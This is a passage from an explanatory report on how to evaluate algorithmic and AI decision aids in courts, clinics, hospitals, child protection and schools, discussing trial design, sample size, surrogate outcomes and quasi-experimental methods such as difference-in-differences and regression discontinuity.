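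When the judge has only two options, comparing decisions with and without the advice still needs only the original three assumptions. The losses that depend on unseen outcomes can be split into a part that the court can observe and a part that random assignment makes equal in both arms, so the unknown part cancels, as it did for false positives. Estimating the loss from following the algorithm, or finding a better rule, requires the further assumption that researchers have seen everything the judge saw, which is why the electronic files from Utah are so useful.

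The Utah trial covered 9,855 first arrests. Its judges were much harsher than the tool, the opposite of the pattern in Dane County. Without the advice, judges demanded cash bail in 52.7% of cases although the tool recommended release. With the advice, this fell to 46.1%. Whether that was an improvement depended on how much weight the researchers gave to different harms. The more weight they gave to cash bail itself as a harm, the wider the range of other weights for which the advice improved decisions. For many combinations of weights, it was unclear from the data whether the advice helped.

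The method therefore leaves a court with a difficult choice of values, and *Triage Score* offers a framework but doesn't construct a score for any court. But a court that counts only false positives and false negatives has also made a choice, because it treats preventing a crime and correctly predicting one as equally good.

### Cases, people, clinicians or sites

Dane County randomised cases. This gives an evaluator many units to compare and puts the same judge in both arms, so a lenient judge can't make one arm look better. The drawback is contamination, in which the advice influences decisions in the arm without it.

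For instance, a judge who has read a hundred printouts may start to give more weight to a defendant's age even when there is no printout. If that improves the judge's unaided decisions, the difference between the arms shrinks and the tool looks less useful than it is. Contamination can also make a tool look better than it is. A doctor who relies on an alert may look less carefully at patients for whom it is switched off, as with the nurses whose unaided skills declined. Imai and colleagues (2020) report evidence consistent with no spillover between cases in Dane County, but a trial that randomises cases can't show what the judge would have done if the county had never introduced the tool.

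Utah randomised defendants, so a person stayed in the same arm for every arrest, but the judges still saw the advice for some defendants and not for others. To keep the advice from the control group's decision-makers, an evaluator can randomise the decision-makers, as researchers did with clinicians in a trial in Kenya. Colleagues may still talk to each other, and an alert may change how a whole ward divides its work. In that case the evaluator may have to randomise entire hospitals or courts.

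Each step up costs information. Cases decided by the same person tend to resemble each other, so 100 cases from one judge tell an evaluator less than one case from each of 100 judges. A standard formula divides the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases per judge and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between judges. With 20 judges, 100 cases each and a ρ of just 0.02, the 2,000 cases are worth about 670 independent ones. The loss is worse for whole sites. If ρ is again 0.02, ten hospitals can never provide more information than 500 independent patients would, however many thousands they treat.

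An evaluator should therefore randomise the smallest unit that keeps contamination tolerable. That unit is probably the case or the defendant for a risk score that a judge reads in a minute, but is more likely to be the clinician for a system that a clinician consults all day and learns from.

### How many cases are enough

The invented trial had only 2,000 cases, so the fall in false negatives from 15% to 13% could easily be due to chance, and so could the fall in true negatives. A trial that randomised cases would need about 4,700 in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false negatives of that size.

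A change in the final outcome can be much harder to detect. If advice altered the outcome for one person in 200, it might cut new crime from 27% to 26.5%. Detecting that would take more than 120,000 cases in each arm, or about a century of hearings in Dane County. A finding of no significant effect on crime therefore doesn't rule out a small benefit, though a county could reasonably ask whether it is worth paying for.

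Even modest targets can be hard to meet. Dane County expected 3,000 to 3,400 first hearings a year, based on earlier figures. Only about 2,200 qualified in the trial's first year, perhaps because police were issuing more citations instead of making arrests. The county agreed to extend the trial by six months.

### Objections to running a trial

Some people object to letting the last digit of a case number influence whether a person goes home. Half the defendants miss out if the tool works, and the other half suffer if it is harmful. Even if people in jail are asked to take part, they may feel unable to refuse.

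These concerns are strongest when there is already good evidence about the tool. After 44 trials on whether AI-assisted colonoscopy finds more polyps, it would be hard to justify denying it to patients in another trial of the same question. But when nobody knows whether a tool helps, people in the control group get the treatment they would have had anyway, and in court a judge still makes every decision. A county that uses the tool for everyone without a trial exposes twice as many people to any harm it does than a trial would, and may never discover that harm. Greiner makes this case in the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024): "Sometimes reforms adopted with the best of intentions have bad effects."

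A court or hospital that intends to adopt the tool everywhere can also introduce it at a few sites at a time, in random order. The sites still waiting serve as the control group. The evaluator then has to separate the tool's effect from changes over time, which is harder than comparing two groups over the same period.

The methodological objections are harder to answer. Trials are slow, and developers keep changing their tools. Dane County began assigning cases in 2017 and heard the final results in January 2024. Those results still describe the same tool, because the Public Safety Assessment is a fixed formula, but a hospital that spent six years testing a language model would get results for a product that is no longer sold. An evaluator can run a new model on the old cases and put bounds on how it would do alone. But the old data can't show how people would respond to the new model's advice,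 because D(1) depends on the advice they actually saw. To keep its estimate of that response up to date, a hospital could continue withholding the advice in a small random share of cases after it adopts the tool, if this is safe.

A trial's results may also apply only where it took place. The recommendations that came with the same scores were harsher than judges' decisions in Wisconsin and more lenient than judges' decisions in Utah, so there is no reason to expect the advice to have the same effect in both states. Danser and colleagues are checking whether the Dane County findings hold in their trials elsewhere.

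Other kinds of study share this problem and are usually confounded as well. Around the time Dane County introduced the tool, it also shortened the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, stopped requiring drug tests of every defendant and began sending text reminders of court dates. These reforms affected both arms of the trial, but a study that compared the years before and after the tool's introduction could have attributed the effects of any of them to the tool.

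Doctors in the control group can now consult a general-purpose chatbot, so the trial may compare the hospital's tool with whatever those doctors use instead. That could be the right comparison for a hospital whose doctors will use chatbots anyway. But the chatbots will improve during the trial and the doctors will get better at using them, so the baseline may be quite different by the end. An evaluator can't prevent this entirely, but can record what the control group uses and report results separately for each period of the trial.

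The results of a trial also have to matter to someone who can act on them. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* acknowledges that the tool did not bring the improvements the county had hoped for. It mentions continuing discussions about pretrial practice but announces no decision on whether judges should keep receiving the printout.

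## Trials that measured both the quality of decisions and their results

In Dane County, the advice changed some of the judges' decisions, but the researchers found no change in what defendants did afterwards. Other researchers, mostly in medicine, have both graded the decisions and followed what happened to people. The grades usually come from experts who read the records and judge whether the clinician chose well. An evaluator can collect these grades within weeks, whereas deaths and missed cancers are rare and take longer to count. But good grades don't guarantee good results, and two groups of experts can grade the same decision differently.

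### Two studies of one tool in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors. In 2025 Penda introduced AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o language model at several points during a visit. The model returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes every decision.

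Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits from the tool's first months, when Penda had given it to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The study found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had it. By the study's count, the tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14.

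Patients' own reports differed much less between the two groups. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

The physicians could judge only what the officer had written. AI Consult checks the notes and flags missing details, so it could improve the record without improving the care. History-taking errors fell the most, by 32%, but a reader can't tell whether the officer never asked a question or just didn't write down the answer. The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4.1, grade the visits. Its grades showed larger improvements than the physicians' did, including 22% fewer treatment errors, perhaps because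 it gives better grades to the kind of note that a language model prompts officers to write.

A randomised trial at Penda then followed patients more closely. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem. Research staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool decided whether each reported event counted. (Even this outcome partly grades decisions, because the safety problems include missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions.)

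The physicians again preferred the notes written with the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer didn't.

Checks on particular illnesses found little improvement either. Officers with the tool made the right choice about antibiotics for 42% of patients with a high fever, compared with 46% for officers without it. There was also no clear difference in how officers treated high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition. The groups were small, so these checks may have missed improvements in care. But the results are also consistent with the tool improving the notes more than the treatment.

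### Why the adjusted result points the other way

In the raw figures, the odds of treatment failure were about 8% higher with the tool (odds ratio about 1.08). After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues found that the odds were 23% lower with it (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, which is nearly the same as the risk when the outcome is this rare.

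The likely explanation is that the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics regardless of which officer is on duty, and officers with the tool see more of those clinics' patients, the tool will look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how large this effect can be.

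| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The tool reduces failures at both clinics, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients it was used for came from the clinic where treatment fails more often.

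The adjusted analysis avoids this by using a separate baseline risk for each clinic and each officer, so one busy officer with many failures can't dominate the result. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The adjusted ratio is the better estimate, but it doesn't establish a benefit. It corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a larger drop in failures, from 2% to 1%.

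A smaller benefit would be hard to detect in primary care. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does. Suppose the tool corrects the treatment in one visit in 14, as the 2025 ratings suggest, and the correction prevents treatment failure in one in 20 of those patients. The tool would then prevent three to four failures per 1,000 visits. That benefit is well within the trial's range, but a trial would need more than 60,000 patients to detect it reliably. Agweyu and colleagues say a trial would need more than 100,000 to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

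Penda might reasonably keep the tool anyway. The language model cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The trial found no serious harm caused by the tool but was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Two plans for the same patient

The Penda ratings do not show whether the better notes described better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) examined this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In each of 660 visits, a community health worker saw the patient and drafted a care plan. A language model commented on the draft, and the worker could then revise it. The researchers kept both versions, so they could compare two plans by the same worker for the same patient.

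A physician then examined the patient independently, provided the actual treatment and graded both plans. The researchers did not reveal which plan was which. For the first few weeks, physicians always saw the draft first because of an error, so the analysis of their grades leaves out those visits. Academic physicians who had never met the patients also graded the plans for 59 of them. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

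The health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of visits after receiving the model's advice, and in 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care. Results on the other measures were less consistent.

| Measure | Draft plans | Change after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error, according to on-site physicians | 64% | −0.9 points* |
| Plan contains an error, according to academic physicians (59 patients) | 63% | −15.8 points |
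| Plan contains an error, according to on-site physicians (same 59 patients) | 93% | −3.6 points* |
| Malaria test for a patient without malaria | 52% | −3.8 points |
| Urine test for a patient without an infection | 7% | +3.7 points |
| Anaemia test for a patient without anaemia | 8% | +5.1 points |
| Wrong treatment for one of the three conditions | 7.4% | −0.4 points* |

\* Could easily be due to chance.

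The researchers chose the 59 patients because the on-site physician had rated the draft as especially harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The academics' ratings therefore can't represent all 660 visits, but it is fair to compare the two groups of physicians on these patients.

Much of their disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The advice led health workers to change their plans for these patients, and the academics thought the changes more valuable than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks, while the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep taking the drugs. To find out who was right, someone would have to follow such patients for years. Because there were only 59 patients, the on-site physicians' ratings are also compatible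 with an improvement of up to 13 points.

Unlike someone who only reads the records, an on-site physician can notice a symptom that the health worker never asked about. But the physician's grade measures how closely a plan matches the physician's own judgement, which can be wrong. These physicians didn't order a test for about nine in ten of the patients who turned out to have anaemia. Still, the laboratory results gave the physicians little reason to prefer the revised plans, because only one of the 27 anaemia tests that the advice led health workers to add found anaemia.

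Laboratory results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan, but they covered only three conditions. High blood pressure, where the academics saw the greatest improvement, was not among them. The study also took place in the dry season, when only 2.6% of the patients tested had malaria, so the advice had little chance to help health workers find missed cases.

For ethical reasons, nobody received treatment based on a health worker's plan, so the study can't show any effect on health. The workers also knew that advice was coming. If this made them draft their plans less carefully than usual, the advice will look more useful than it is.

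### Breast cancers found and missed

Breast screening programmes see so many women that researchers can wait and count the cancers that radiologists missed. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in Sweden to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. The AI system scored each mammogram, sent it to one radiologist if the risk was low or two if it was high, and marked suspicious areas. Early results showed that AI-supported screening reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

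Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and treating them exposes women to unnecessary surgery and drugs. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and either before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher.

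The researchers set out to show that AI was at most 20% worse than standard screening, and the result narrowly met that limit. They did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer presents the 12% difference as a reduction. Encouragingly, fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were large or of an aggressive type, but the journal abstract reports these counts only descriptively.

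Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355). The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the result is weaker than it looks because most of the difference comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, and the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity would have risen to about 78% even if the number of interval cancers hadn't fallen.

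The trial randomly assigned women to two groups of almost equal size, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. The 65 additional diagnoses in the AI group may be cancers that a later screening would otherwise have found, or cancers that would never have caused harm. If the next screening rounds find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the other group, the system probably found the additional cancers early.

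A programme short of radiologists may not need AI to find more cancers, as long as results stay the same and the radiologists have much less work. The trial gives good evidence of both. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups.

### Hospital warnings and deaths

Deaths are easier to interpret than extra cancer diagnoses, and they are common enough in hospitals for a large trial to detect an effect. (The Nairobi trial recorded only six deaths.) One large hospital trial tested the CONCERN Early Warning System, which detects when nurses are worried. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to take more measurements and write more notes, sometimes before the patient's vital signs clearly change. The system turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red score that the whole care team can see, which can alert a doctor to a concern the nurse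 may already have.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 units in four US hospitals and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. They counted 181 deaths in units with the CONCERN score and 265 in units without it. NEJM Journal Watch gives the rates as 0.55% and 0.95%, or one death prevented for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower with the score (confidence interval about 22% to 47%).

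Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%. Hospitals usually see these transfers as a bad sign, and the developers had trained the model to predict them along with deaths, cardiac arrests and sepsis. Doctors may have saved lives by moving patients to intensive care sooner, but an evaluator who measured only transfers would have concluded that the tool harmed patients.

The increase in transfers also makes the death count harder to interpret. Rossetti and colleagues followed each patient only to the first bad event, so the 181 and 265 deaths apparently exclude patients who died after an unplanned transfer. Since the tool increased transfers, it could have lowered the count without saving anyone. It is unclear how much of the difference this explains. Counting every death in hospital by the unit where the patient first stayed would be more reliable.

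A trial in Saudi Arabia also found fewer deaths, with a much simpler tool. NEJM Journal Watch describes an alert for possible sepsis, based on a three-component score, which 45 wards introduced at different times over two years. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that deaths in hospital within 90 days fell, and that patients with an alert were more likely to have a lactate test and receive intravenous fluids. These changes in care are consistent with the fall in deaths. The wards also trained their staff to respond to the alerts, so the trial measured the combined effect of the alerts and the training.

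### Hospital records as a check on child protection

A child protection agency's own records are a poor test of its decisions because those decisions help to create the recorded outcomes, as with the hotline calls in Allegheny County. Grimon and Mills (2025) used hospital records instead in *Better Together?*, a randomised trial in a large Colorado county.

Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly selected families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

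The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and the score did not make them more likely to investigate the children with the highest scores. An evaluator who judged decisions by their agreement with the tool would have seen no improvement. But children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group (p = 0.046).

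Grimon and Mills found that investigations shifted towards children in greater danger. They suggest that workers with the score did not have to piece together a family's history, so they had more time to think about the new allegation.

The evidence is promising but not firm. The researchers had specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combined them. All six became less common, though none of the falls was significant at the usual 5% level. A simple count of these visits fell by 13% (p = 0.100). Two other results strengthen the evidence. Children did no better than the control group when a technical problem hid a score that the team should have seen. Overall hospital use also did not change significantly, so families probably weren't just avoiding hospitals.

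The agency's own measures showed no clear effect. The trial was too small to provide much evidence about foster care, since it had only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15% change in removals. Later reports of maltreatment are also an unreliable measure, because they depend on who is watching the child. Reports from the police, which investigators confirm relatively often, fell by 12.5% and those from people working in education rose by 7.6%, though either change could be due to chance.

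In a second trial, in Northampton County, the score had a more visible effect on decisions. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 referrals. When supervisors had the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The children may have been safer, but some of the fall could follow directly from the placements, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that led to the report. Hospital records, like those in Colorado, would help to show whether the children also came to less harm.

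### When a measure of decisions can stand in for the outcome

Few buyers can wait for a trial with 100,000 patients, so most will have to rely on something they can measure sooner. Medical statisticians call this a surrogate outcome, and drug trials often use one, for example by measuring blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes.

A surrogate can be correlated with the outcome even when improving the surrogate doesn't help patients. For example, patients with good notes may do better only because good clinicians write good notes, in which case a tool that improved only the notes would help nobody. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test than correlation. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and among patients with the same value of the surrogate, those who had the treatment must do no better or worse than those who didn't. In other words, the treatment's whole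 effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogate.

Suppose half the notes at a clinic are good. Treatment fails for 1% of patients with good notes and 3% of those with poor ones, so it fails for 2% overall. A new tool raises the share of good notes to 70%. If note quality meets Prentice's criterion, the failure rate will fall to 1.6%.

But if the tool only prompts staff to fill in missing details and treatment stays the same, the 20 patients in every hundred whose notes improve will still have a 3% risk of failure, and the overall rate will stay at 2%. An evaluator could detect this by comparing failure rates among patients with good notes. Treatment would fail for 1% of them without the tool and 1.57% with it, so the criterion would not hold.

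Agweyu and colleagues had the notes of 2,000 patients rated. At a failure rate of about 2%, only around 40 of them would have had a treatment failure, which is too few for this check to be useful.

Even a large trial might give the wrong answer, because sorting patients by the quality of their notes undoes the randomisation. If the tool helped staff write good notes about difficult cases, the patients with good notes would be sicker in the group with the tool than in the group without it. Treatment would then fail for more of them, even if the tool was helping.

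Many trials of similar tools would provide better evidence. If the tools that improve notes the most also improve health the most, an evaluator could predict a new tool's effect on health from its effect on notes. So far, there are too few trials to do this, and they measure decisions in too many different ways. A pattern found among note-checking tools also might not hold for a tool that works differently, such as a warning system that brings a doctor to the bedside.

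In the meantime, evaluators can choose measures that a tool cannot improve just by changing the record. In Kano, one such measure was whether a patient with a positive laboratory test for malaria would get the right drug and dose. A health worker can't improve that result by writing a fuller note, and doctors already know that the right drug works. The measure would still miss other harms, such as longer visits leaving less time for the next patient.

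## Comparisons without a trial

Many organisations give a tool to everyone before anyone thinks of testing it. In the early 2000s Virginia's courts began using risk scores to help sentence some offenders, and in 2012 Wisconsin began scoring its public middle-school students on their risk of dropping out. Neither state chose at random who would get the advice, so an evaluator has to estimate the counterfactual baseline another way. The comparison group might be cases from before the tool arrived, cases at sites still waiting for it, cases whose scores fell just short of its threshold, or cases with similar recorded characteristics. Each of these comparisons needs an assumption in place of random assignment.

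### Before and after

The easiest comparison is between outcomes before and after a tool is introduced, and it is still common. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, a 2025 review, found only six studies, three of which used this design. The comparison is valid only if outcomes would have stayed the same without the tool, which is often untrue because of when the tool was bought. A hospital that buys an alert after an unusually bad year will probably have fewer deaths the next year even if the alert has no effect.

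An interrupted time series is a better version, in which the evaluator projects a trend from many months of earlier data and compares it with what happened. Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019) did this for the research organisation MDRC in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. They studied Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted the tool in June 2014. From the earlier trend, they expected 51% of people arrested that December to face money bail. The actual figure was 40%, and there was no sign that more people missed court or faced new charges.

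When the county introduced the tool, it was also training its magistrates and judges in how to make release decisions, and its leadership changed soon afterwards. To see how much the tool itself had done, Redcross and colleagues looked at the first decision after an arrest, which a magistrate makes before staff have prepared the tool's report. Magistrates' decisions left 57% of people in detention, compared with a projected 73%, so most of the change happened before anyone saw a score.

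Judges saw the report at the next hearing, but by then the magistrates' new leniency had changed which defendants were left. People charged with domestic violence are an exception, because the law generally leaves their release to a judge. Among them, 51% faced money bail, against a projected 54%, so the report itself seems to have changed little, at least in those cases. The judges had also been using a different risk tool since 2011, so the baseline was not unaided judgement.

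The answer can also depend on how long the evaluation lasts. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined a 2011 Kentucky law that made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only a little, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes also increased. An evaluation that ended after a few months would have overstated the lasting change in bail practice.

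### Sites that start at different times

Sites still waiting for a tool can serve as a control group even if nobody randomised the order of adoption. Suppose deaths fall from 30 to 24 per 1,000 patients at hospitals that adopt an alert, and from 28 to 25 at hospitals that haven't yet. The first group improved by six and the second by three, so the estimated effect is three fewer deaths per 1,000. Economists call this difference-in-differences. The two groups needn't start at the same level, but the evaluator must assume that without the alert, death rates would have changed by the same amount in both.

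Comparing changes at hospitals that adopted a tool early with changes at those that adopted it later relies on the assumption that, without the tool, both groups would have changed at the same rate. The usual check is to compare their trends in the years before either group had the tool. If the early adopters were already improving faster, the assumption is doubtful. This happens easily, because the hospitals that volunteer to go first often have energetic managers who are changing other things too.

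A less obvious mistake is to use early adopters as the comparison for later ones. Suppose deaths at one hospital fall by three per 1,000 in the alert's first year and by another three in the second, as staff learn to respond to it. Another hospital adopts the alert in that second year, and its deaths also fall by three per 1,000. Comparing the two hospitals over that year gives an effect of zero, although the alert helped at both.

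Randomising the order in which wards start using a tool, as the Saudi sepsis trial did, avoids the bias that arises when keen volunteers go first. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* is the protocol for another such trial. The trial will compare the system with usual care based on conventional early-warning scores and record what staff do after an alert, such as calling a critical care doctor.

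Even when hospitals adopt a tool in random order, the patients treated without it come mostly from the earlier months. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, includes a study by Dean and colleagues of a pneumonia tool that groups of US hospitals introduced in turn. Among 6,848 patients, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with the tool. How much of that reduction can be credited to the tool depends on how well the analysis accounted for other changes over those months, such as a milder flu season.

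### Just above and just below a threshold

Many tools send an alert only when a score crosses a fixed cutoff, so an evaluator can compare cases on either side of it, an approach called a regression discontinuity design. *Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests* applies it to a blood test for prostate cancer, where results above a cutoff carry an "abnormal" flag. Men just above and just below the cutoff have practically the same risk of cancer, so if the rate of follow-up testing jumps there, the flag must be the reason. Random measurement error also helps, because chance then partly determines which side of the cutoff a person falls on.

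Suppose a hospital scores each patient once, at admission, and staff get an alert if the score is 60 or more. An evaluator counts how many patients at each score later die or need intensive care.

| Score at admission | 54 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 62 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert sent | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Died or needed intensive care | 14% | 16% | 18% | 15% | 17% | 19% |

On average, 17% of patients with an alert died or needed intensive care, compared with 16% of those without one. This difference makes the alert seem slightly harmful because patients with higher scores were sicker to begin with. On both sides of the alert threshold, the rate rises by one percentage point for each point of the score. If the pattern among patients without an alert had continued, 20% of those who scored 60 would have died or needed intensive care. Only 15% did, so the estimated effect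 of the alert is a reduction of five percentage points.

The estimate is noisy because it depends on extending a line fitted to few patients. With 200 patients at each score, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14 points lower to four points higher. If the hospital had instead randomly chosen which of the same 1,200 patients got an alert, the interval would be less than half as wide.

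The evaluator must assume that without the alert the rate would have risen smoothly through 60. This assumption fails if something else starts at the same score, such as a rule that moves those patients to beds near the nurses' station, or if staff can nudge scores across 60. An evaluator can check whether patients on the two sides have similar ages and illnesses, whether suspiciously many scores fall on one side, and whether the rate already jumped at 60 before the hospital switched the alert on.

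Even if every check succeeds, the five points apply only to patients who score about 60. No patient who scored 90 went without an alert, and none who scored 30 got one, so there is nothing to compare them with. A patient who scores 90 may look so ill that staff would act without an alert. If the alert did nothing for anyone above 75, the table would be the same. In a randomised trial, patients at every score would appear in both groups, as *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology* explains. The threshold result is most useful to a hospital considering a small change to the threshold.

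### A hospital alert at 65

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) used this design at Stanford Hospital in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. Another of Epic's models scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a patient's score reaches 65, an alert prompts the nurse and doctor to meet and work through a checklist. Of 9,938 patients, 963 had their highest score within seven points of this threshold. For patients at the threshold, the alert and meeting together reduced the share who had a cardiac arrest, an emergency team call or a transfer to intensive care by 10.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

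The checks supported the comparison. Patients on either side of the cutoff were similar, scores did not pile up at 65, and data from before the alert went live showed no clear jump there. But the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included patients more than nine points from the cutoff. The estimate for deaths was close to zero, with a range of about six points either way. Emergency calls and transfers also depend on staff decisions, as in the CONCERN trial, so fewer of them don't necessarily mean healthier patients. More than half of the patients who reached 65 went on to score above 72, too far from the cutoff for the main analysis.

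Using each patient's highest score creates another problem because, as *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) points out, that score may come from a reading taken after an alert changed the patient's care. Suppose 100 patients would peak at 66, and 20 of them have a bad outcome with or without an alert. Another 100 would peak at 80. The alert prompts staff to give oxygen, which keeps the scores of 50 of these patients from rising above 66, but all 50 would have recovered anyway. The evaluator sees 150 patients who peaked at 66, of whom 20, or 13%, had a bad outcome. If the rate just below the line is 20%, the alert will appear to have prevented harm even though it prevented none.

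Gallo and colleagues expected any distortion of this kind to hide a benefit, but in this example it creates an apparent one. Such a distortion would also leave unusually many patients just above the line, and they found no such excess. They report that the scores of patients near the line usually peaked soon after first crossing it, but this is less reassuring because an alert that stopped scores from rising would have the same effect.

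An evaluator can avoid the problem by using a reading from before any alert could have changed care, but many patients below the threshold on that reading will cross it later. Models that change during a study make the design harder still, because an update can move the same patient across the threshold. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) covers such models.

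### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) applied the threshold design to Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. The system labelled each student as low, moderate or high risk, and the state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first. It predicted well, with an AUROC of 0.80 among about 215,000 eighth-grade students. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated from high school on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk students.

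The evidence that it helped is much weaker. The researchers compared 1,888 students very close to the line between moderate and high risk. A high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from a decrease of two points to an increase of nearly 12. When they included students up to twice as far from the line, the estimate halved to 2.4 points.

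This comparison is also between two labels rather than between having the system and not having it. Suppose a school has ten tutoring places, and the labels' only effect is to move some of them from moderate-risk students to high-risk ones. Students just above the high-risk cutoff would do better than those just below it, even if the school's total number of graduates stayed the same.

It is hard to say why the effect was not clearer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state never told schools what to do about a score or systematically recorded what they did. The help may have failed, or students may not have received any. Two earlier trials of similar systems, which randomised 73 and 41 schools, were not encouraging either. In the larger one, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not change.

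Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student, and another only on facts about the school and district, such as average test scores and local incomes. Of the 11% of students the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the school-based model. The researchers argue that if help adds five percentage points to the chance of graduating for anyone who isn't nearly certain to graduate, it will do as much good in either group.

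That conclusion assumes that help benefits all students equally. The full model finds 39 students in every hundred who would otherwise drop out, and the school-based model finds 32. If help makes a difference only to these students, individual scores would do about a fifth better. But the students picked by the school-based model had better attendance and test scores, so they may be easier to help, and nobody has measured which group benefits more.

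Choosing by school also misses struggling students in good schools. But it lets the state pay for things that help everyone in a school, such as smaller classes, and five schools accounted for 10% of Wisconsin's dropouts. The approach works there because poverty is concentrated in certain districts, and the researchers warn against assuming that it would work in a place like New York City.

### Two estimates from Virginia

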